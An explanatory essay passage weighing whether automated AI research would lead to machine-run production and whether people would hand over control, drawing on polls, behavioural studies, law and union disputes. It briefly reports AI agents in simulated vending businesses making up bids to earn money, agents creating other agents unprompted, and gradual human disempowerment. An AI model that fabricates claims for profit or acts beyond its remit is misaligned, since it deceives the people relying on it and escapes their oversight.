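Cotra thinks automated AI research would soon lead to automated physical work, because the resulting systems would need far less data to learn new skills. In Planned Obsolescence, she expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. By parity, millions of AI researchers would be at work in place of today's thousands.

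Better training methods have already improved robots a lot. In Figure's trial in rented homes, a change in training alone raised the same robot's success rate from 9% to 56%. An AI that invented methods as good as the best human ones could produce more such gains without any change to the robots' hands. Epoch's test measured almost exactly this ability, on language models instead of robots, and the agents failed. TasteVal suggests that agents may soon succeed.

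METR saw no sign that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this. After reading METR's report, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

The argument against her view is that thinking is only part of research. Suppose a project takes a year, with four months of thinking and eight of experiments. If AI thinks 100 times faster, the project still takes eight months and a day. It would be shorter if AI also chose experiments well enough to need only half as many, or if more laboratories worked at the same time, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. OpenAI expects a similar limit in its own work, where computing power for experiments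 could matter more as other obstacles disappear.

Physical materials also add delays. To find out whether a seal lasts five years, engineers can heat it so that it ages faster. By a common rule of thumb, the speed of many chemical reactions about doubles with every 10 °C rise, so a test at 40 °C above normal would run about 16 times as fast and take just under four months. But the hot seal may fail in a way that a cool one never would, and only the slow test can show whether it did. Chip plants also face delays because wafers spend months in production.

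The number of robots also matters, because a robot's skill has to be tested on real objects. If a robot makes *n* attempts without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. A robot that folds a box every 12 seconds can make that many in ten hours. If the task is a pump replacement that takes two hours, one robot would need 250 days without a break, but 250 robots could finish in a day.

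Cotra's claim is therefore most convincing for general hand-eye skills, which thousands of robots can practise at once and partly in simulation. It is much weaker for chipmaking, metallurgy and other trades where mistakes may take months to show. Very capable AI would probably waste fewer experiments than people do and might find quicker ones, but it would still need laboratories and pilot plants to run them. Robots already in use could make many of the practice attempts in the course of their work, if plant owners let them work on real pumps before they had proved reliable.

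## Evidence on whether people would hand over control

Robots will get to practise on real pumps only if plant owners let them, and the same is true of every other job in a society without workers. An owner can delegate a task, such as fitting a new pump, or a decision, such as which pumps to replace and when. Both choices are easy to reverse while somebody still knows how to do the job, has the tools and can switch the machines off. Once those people have retired and the plant can't run for a day without its software, the owner still has the legal right to take back control but can no longer do so.

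People can depend on machines without losing control of them. Farmers couldn't go back to working without machinery, but a tractor doesn't run until somebody starts it. People risk losing control when they depend on machines that can operate without human help.

### What people tell pollsters

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults about decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without supervision, and between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, didn't want AI involved at all. Others would accept it as an assistant, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

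Better machines might not make people much more willing to hand over control. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a telephone poll in which 1,397 adults were asked to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a person at reading medical scans. Only 3% wanted to rely on AI alone, while 81% wanted AI and a person together and 14% wanted only a person. But the question didn't mention cost, and a patient who had to pay for the human reader, or wait a month for one, might answer differently.

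In a spring poll by YouGov (2026), 23% of Americans trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 32% to make unbiased ones. In June, YouGov asked 1,126 people what they would let AI do with no human review or oversight. About two thirds would definitely not let it fly a passenger plane they were on, and 57% would definitely not let it drive their family on the highway. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) covers war, with answers from 2,200 adults. The table shows how many people in these polls would accept a machine acting on its own.

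| What the machine would do | Share who would accept it | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| Decide by itself to take a life in war | 29% | ARI |
| Negotiate the price of a major purchase for them | 28% | YouGov |
| Decide whether they get a mortgage or loan | 25% | YouGov |
| Supervise them at work, setting their tasks and schedule | 15% | Quinnipiac University |
| Make the final call on hiring, loans or parole | under 10% | Rutgers University |
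| Read medical scans alone, though proven more accurate | 3% | Quinnipiac University |

The wording of the questions affects these numbers a lot. Loans appear twice in the table, at 25% and at under 10%, probably because the Rutgers researchers also offered the option of letting AI assist, which many people prefer to a plain yes or no. In ARI's poll, 75% agreed that lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment" and only 11% disagreed, yet 29% of the same people agreed when asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life.

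None of these polls covered a factory manager's everyday decisions, such as which pump to replace or how much steel to order, and people may care very little who makes them. According to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that 74% of Americans wanted AI to play a role in forecasting the weather and 70% in detecting financial crime, while 60% opposed any role for it in decisions about how to govern the country. Ordering steel seems closer to forecasting the weather than to governing. If so, the polls are compatible with a society that readily gives up most of its production decisions but keeps control of the courts, the army and the hospitals.

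Polls outside the United States show a similar pattern. The Collective Intelligence Project, a group that studies public input into AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, and only 8.4% wanted another person to do so, while half wanted to decide for themselves after an AI helped them understand the issues. 70.6% said an AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decided more accurately than people. The participants came from an online panel, and two thirds were under 35, so they don't represent the world's population.

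In the same survey, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports 38% for an earlier round. The group's annual review, *Democracy and AI*, reports 58% when the comparison is with local representatives, which is hard to reconcile with the other two figures. Whichever figure is right, it reflects disappointment with politicians as much as confidence in AI.

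People who use AI often are far more willing to give it authority. In YouGov's June poll, 69% of workers who used AI at least daily would let it assign their tasks and set their schedule, compared with 14% of workers who never used it. Using AI may make people more accepting of it, in which case resistance will fade as use spreads, or people who like AI may simply use it more. Trends over time favour the second explanation. According to Rutgers, the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% in under two years, but the share confident that AI would act in the public interest stayed at 46%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year.

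People also put up with more automated management than they say they would accept. In Quinnipiac's poll, 80% said they would be unwilling to take a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor, yet most American firms already use software to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff.

### Dropping an algorithm after one mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments, each with about 200 to 1,000 participants, in which people chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's upcoming forecasts or a human's. In most of the experiments, the task was to predict how well real business students had done, using their application data. Before choosing, some participants watched the model make forecasts, some watched a person or made forecasts themselves, some did both and some did neither.

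People's errors on the students were 15 to 29% larger than the model's. But participants who had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake, a pattern called algorithm aversion.

Every robot makes mistakes that people can see, and those mistakes can make people less willing to hand over control. ZhaoFeng's robots failed about once an hour, and an owner who watched them might go back to human workers even if the humans failed more often.

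A later paper by the same researchers, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that letting people make small adjustments to an algorithm's forecasts reduced their aversion to using it. Participants forecast students' test scores and could choose to use a model. About a third used it when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. A limit of 2 percentiles worked nearly as well, so people seem to have wanted some control without caring how much. Participants who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and readier to use an algorithm again.

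That result suggests that people will keep asking for some control, but also that a token amount will satisfy them. For example, a plant manager who can move the robots' maintenance schedule by a day might feel in charge of a plant that software runs.

### Preferring an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the opposite of aversion in six experiments. In the first, about 200 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, but some thought that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

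weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

When people believed advice came from an algorithm, they moved their estimates 45% of the way toward it on average, compared with 30% when they believed it came from other people. For someone who first guessed 160 pounds and was advised 180, that means settling on 169 in the first case and 166 in the second. Participants also gave algorithms more weight when forecasting romantic attraction and the popularity of songs.

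The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, while Dietvorst's did. Among Logg's participants, 88% preferred the algorithm's estimate to another person's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

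Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* cites another explanation, that people accept algorithms more readily for decisions about others than about themselves. This is plausible and would fit the polls on medical scans, but it remains a suggestion.

The pattern implies that experts will resist handing production over to machines the longest. A chip engineer who trusts her own judgement and has watched the software fail has more reason to overrule it than a new owner who never learned the trade and sees only the monthly results.

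### Delegating to agents

Using an AI agent differs from asking for a single answer, such as a weight estimate, because the agent acts and somebody has to decide how much to check. In the Collective Intelligence Project's earlier round, around eight in ten participants said they preferred an agent that asks permission before acting in high-stakes matters such as money or medicine, even if that made it slower. Among people who used AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it made an error.

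In practice, people seem less strict about keeping control. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks for permission before it takes certain steps. New users turned off these requests in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, so they gave up many decisions but could still take them back. Mistakes in software are usually easy to undo, which makes delegation easier there than in physical work, where a mistake such as draining the wrong pipe would be harder to reverse.

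People also delegate for worse reasons than trust, such as to profit from a lie without telling it themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people. In one task, participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves, but only 12 to 16% were when they could have a machine report it and tell it to aim for accuracy or for profit. The vague instruction meant they didn't have to ask for a lie. AI agents running simulated vending businesses have also made up bids when told to make money, so an owner may find it convenient not to look closely at how a profitable agent works.

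All these studies lasted minutes or months, and every participant could stop using the machine at any time. They are good evidence of why people delegate tasks and decisions, but offer almost none about how people would act once stopping had become difficult.

### Directors, stop buttons and ownerless software

In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, every director on a corporation's board must be a human being, so neither an AI nor another company can be a director. But the board only has to direct the business and may leave running it to others, so nothing obvious stops human directors from approving whatever a machine proposes. Delaware's courts do expect directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company, which gives shareholders some grounds to sue a board that makes no such effort.

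In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), law professor Frank Fagan expects owners to delegate even the monitoring in some fields. He argues that owners give managers discretion because nobody can write down in advance what to do about every late shipment or rumour about a supplier. That discretion is worth less where software can compute the right decision. Fagan notes that no corporation has eliminated managerial discretion yet, because circumstances change in ways nobody foresees. One company in the United Arab Emirates has put an AI on its board, but only as an observer.

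Fagan's example of what might follow is an automated newsletter. Software gathers articles, emails them to subscribers, collects the fees and pays for its own server. If the record of who owns it were lost, it would keep running, but nobody would pay tax on its income, so it could undercut taxed rivals. The economist Tyler Cowen has raised a similar problem about agents that create other agents without anyone telling them to. He thinks nobody owns the new agents.

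Fagan thinks old property rules can handle this. If software can be traced to an owner, what it produces belongs to that owner, much as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. If the software can't be traced, the first person to gain access to it and take custody should own it, and governments could pay bounties to encourage people to try. The problem looks easier for robot factories than for newsletters, since a factory stands on land that has an owner. But a legal owner may have little practical control over the factory.

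European law goes further and regulates the machines themselves. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee any "high-risk" system while it is in use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or help run water and electricity supplies. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into products.

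The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers robots more directly. A machine that learns must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine must be able to receive information from it remotely and to stop it or send it to a safe position. The regulation does not require anyone on site, so a factory without workers could probably comply with one person in a distant control room, as long as that person could stop the machines.

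A person who can stop a machine may not do so at the right moment. Ben Green, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to the software when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right. Rules requiring human oversight therefore do more to ensure that a person can switch a machine off than to ensure that the person judges its actions well.

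### Hyundai's union and the Atlas robot

Some workers have tried to keep robots out of their factories. In January 2026 the South Korean carmaker Hyundai presented Atlas, a humanoid robot from its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, and announced that it would use the robots in its factories. The company's main union replied that "not a single robot" would enter the production floor without an agreement between labour and management (Lee Su-jeong, 2026, *Hyundai union moves to block humanoid robots on production lines*).

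The union was worried because it calculated that robots would be cheaper than workers. A worker earns about 100 million won ($68,000) a year, so staffing one post around the clock takes three workers and 300 million won a year. After the purchase, a robot costs only its maintenance. *Optimus joins Tesla’s line, but Atlas can’t even cross Hyundai’s plant* (Chea, 2026) cites market estimates of about 200 million won for an Atlas. At those prices, the robot would pay for itself in eight months if it worked as fast as a person and rarely broke down, which nobody has yet shown.

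By June the union was preparing to use a strike over pay to win job protections against Atlas as well (Lee Min-hyung, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, 2026). It struck for a total of 60 hours, including its first full-day walkout in ten years. Industry estimates put Hyundai's losses from the strikes at about 55,200 vehicles and 2.3 trillion won in sales (The Korea Times, *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal*, 2026).

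In its settlement with the union, Hyundai raised pay and agreed to share information about new projects. Both sides accepted that robotics and "physical AI" were essential to the company's survival and agreed to discuss employment further when new businesses start, according to The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor's South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal* (2026) adds that the company will hire 500 technical workers by 2028 and that 61.5% of those voting approved the deal. None of these accounts mentions a veto over robots.

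Atlas will start work in 2028 at Hyundai's plant in the US state of Georgia, where the Korean union can't block it. The union had already complained that Hyundai was moving production there. Chea argues that Tesla, which has no company-wide union, can put its humanoids to work without negotiating, while Hyundai falls behind.

The strikes may also have strengthened the case for robots. The 2.3 trillion won in lost sales would buy about 11,500 Atlas robots at their estimated price, though lost sales aren't the same as lost profits.

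Not all unions resist humanoid robots. Susanne Bieller, general secretary of the International Federation of Robotics, told Chea that Germany's strong unions understand the benefits of humanoids and support them. She represents the robot industry, which has an interest in that claim, but Mercedes-Benz is testing humanoids in Hungary without much trouble.

### A strike at Samsung's chip plants

A dispute at Samsung in the spring of 2026 showed how much a union's power depends on the employer still needing people to run the machines. Workers in the chip business wanted a larger share of booming profits, and more than 90% of voters in the main union backed a strike. According to Clubic's *Samsung a trouvé la solution aux grèves dans ses usines de mémoire* (2026), a French report, output fell by more than half on the foundry lines, which make chips to other companies' designs and need the most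 labour, but by only 18% in the heavily automated memory plants.

A strike is the nearest thing to Cotra's thought experiment in real industry, though it falls well short of a full test. Managers, contractors and non-strikers were still there, the machines had stocks of materials, and the strike was too short to show the effects of wear. An 18% loss over a short strike might become 100% after a few months of unrepaired faults.

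The workers won the dispute. Saleem (2026), in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, reports that they will get a bonus worth 10.5% of operating profit if profits pass certain thresholds, which could mean about $400,000 this year for each employee in the memory business. Saleem reads Samsung's plan for chip plants without workers by 2030 as an answer to the union. The timing doesn't quite fit, because Samsung has talked about such plants since 2023, according to Clubic. Clubic also reports that Samsung gives efficiency and quality as its reasons. The strike may still have made the plan more urgent.

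Samsung has made real progress in one part of its business, the packaging lines where finished chips get their casings. On the lines it has converted, which are a small fraction of its plants, the company reports about 85% fewer production staff, nearly 90% fewer equipment failures and more than double the efficiency. Samsung has also begun sharing live data with more than 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers, so their engineers can diagnose broken machines remotely.

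Repairs are still the obstacle. In September Samsung set up a permanent team to develop robots for its chip plants, probably starting with maintenance. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* (2026) describes the work as at an early stage. The team first has to standardise the procedures, because parts sit in different places on different machines. Samsung will also show a humanoid robot for precision manufacturing at the CES trade show in January, according to Kim's *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027* (2026). Exame's *Não é só o smartphone* (2026) notes that the available information doesn't show how often people have to intervene. The 2030 date is therefore a goal with little public evidence behind it, though TSMC, SK Hynix and Intel have set much the same goal.

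### Terms on the docks

Dockworkers have won stronger contract limits on automation than carmakers' unions have. The International Longshoremen's Association, whose members work in ports from Maine to Texas, struck for three days in October 2024. Its current contract runs until September 2030 and bans fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery "devoid of human interaction". It still allows semi-automated machines.

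In 1960, the West Coast dockworkers' union let employers bring in new machinery in return for payments into a fund for guaranteed wages and early retirement. Los Angeles and Long Beach now have some of the most automated port terminals in the country.

Both bargains worked because companies can't move a port like Savannah when they dislike the terms, whereas Hyundai could send Atlas abroad. Even so, ships can call at other ports, and the ban lapses in 2030 unless the union wins it again. These workers can renegotiate every few years, but they have leverage only as long as a strike still hurts employers.

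### Losing control without deciding to

Polls and strikes are evidence of whether people would refuse a proposal to hand over control. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that nobody may ever make such a proposal. They say economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can replace people in each of those roles, the institutions lose a reason to do what people want.

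Competition then pushes people to hand over the remaining control. A firm that lets machines make quick decisions takes customers from one that waits for a manager's approval, and a state that automates its administration and army gains on one that doesn't. Each step looks sensible to whoever takes it. Losing control in one area also makes it harder to keep in others, as when firms that no longer need workers use their money to shape the laws that might have protected workers. This can happen without any AI seeking power or anyone choosing the outcome.

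A small calculation shows how this could work without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that a share *s* of the economy belongs to firms that delegate their decisions, that these firms grow at a yearly rate *d*, and that the rest grow at a rate *k*. After *t* years the delegating firms' share is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *s*)/*s*) × ((1 + *k*)/(1 + *d*))^*t*)

If delegating firms start with 10% of the economy and grow by 10% a year while the rest grows by 2%, they make up half of the economy after 29 years. If they grow by 30% a year, it takes nine years. If they grow by only 3% a year, it takes about 225 years.

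So the argument depends on how much it costs to keep people in charge. At present it seems to cost little, and sometimes to save money. Anthropic's office shop did better with a person checking its purchases, and the two shops that agents run with more freedom have lost money. One remote worker could look after about 28 of Ultra's packing robots, so the wages would add little to the cost of each robot. The cost would rise if machines became so fast or so good that waiting for human approval meant losing most of the benefit, as it would in a chess match. Kulveit and colleagues describe that later stage, so today's failures are weak evidence against their argument.

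Another objection is that owners would stay in control of AI systems that obey them, however much they delegated. Obedience may protect the owners for a while, but it does little for people who own nothing, and an owner whose rivals delegate everything must do the same or go out of business.

### What might slow the drift

Voters could insist on keeping people in charge. In the Rutgers survey, 59% wanted strict regulation of AI, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, and 74% in Quinnipiac's poll thought the government wasn't doing enough. Such majorities don't always get their way. With strong support from the truckers' union, California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 requiring a trained person aboard heavy driverless trucks, but the governor vetoed both. Politicians also have to consider that the trucks or factories might move to another state.

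Liability gives companies a reason to be careful about handing over control. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and made the airline pay. In the EU, new rules on defective products cover software, including AI, from 9 December 2026. The ruling and the EU rules hold a person or company responsible for what a machine does, but they don't require a human to make the decisions. If a machine causes fewer accidents than a manager, liability gives companies a reason to delegate to it.

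AI companies might also agree to hold back. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that companies set evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with evidence of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports their suggested yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

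(1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × ... × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

A model that always gives the right word a one-in-four chance scores 4, and lower scores are better. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

A limit on ability would not stop society from handing its factories to machines no cleverer than people, and it would bind only the companies that signed. It is also unclear whom the public would trust to enforce it. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), the most common answer to who should be trusted with decisions about AI was an independent scientific or ethics board, with only 22%, while AI companies got 14%.

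In his conversation with Cotra, Lee replies that he doubts people would put up with taking orders through an earpiece. Quinnipiac's poll gives him some support, since 80% of Americans would refuse an AI supervisor. But 15%, or about 40 million adults, would accept one, and Lee guessed that an AI-run society would need tens of millions of helpers worldwide. Willingness was highest, at 20%, in households with incomes below $50,000. Uber drivers have taken orders from an app for years, and an AI that paid well could probably find enough workers.

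Organised refusal threatens a robot-run system more than individual distaste does, because it can work without everyone taking part. Samsung's foundry workers could halve their lines' output, which gave them a say in how the company shared its profits. The memory workers had less leverage because they could cut output by less than a fifth.
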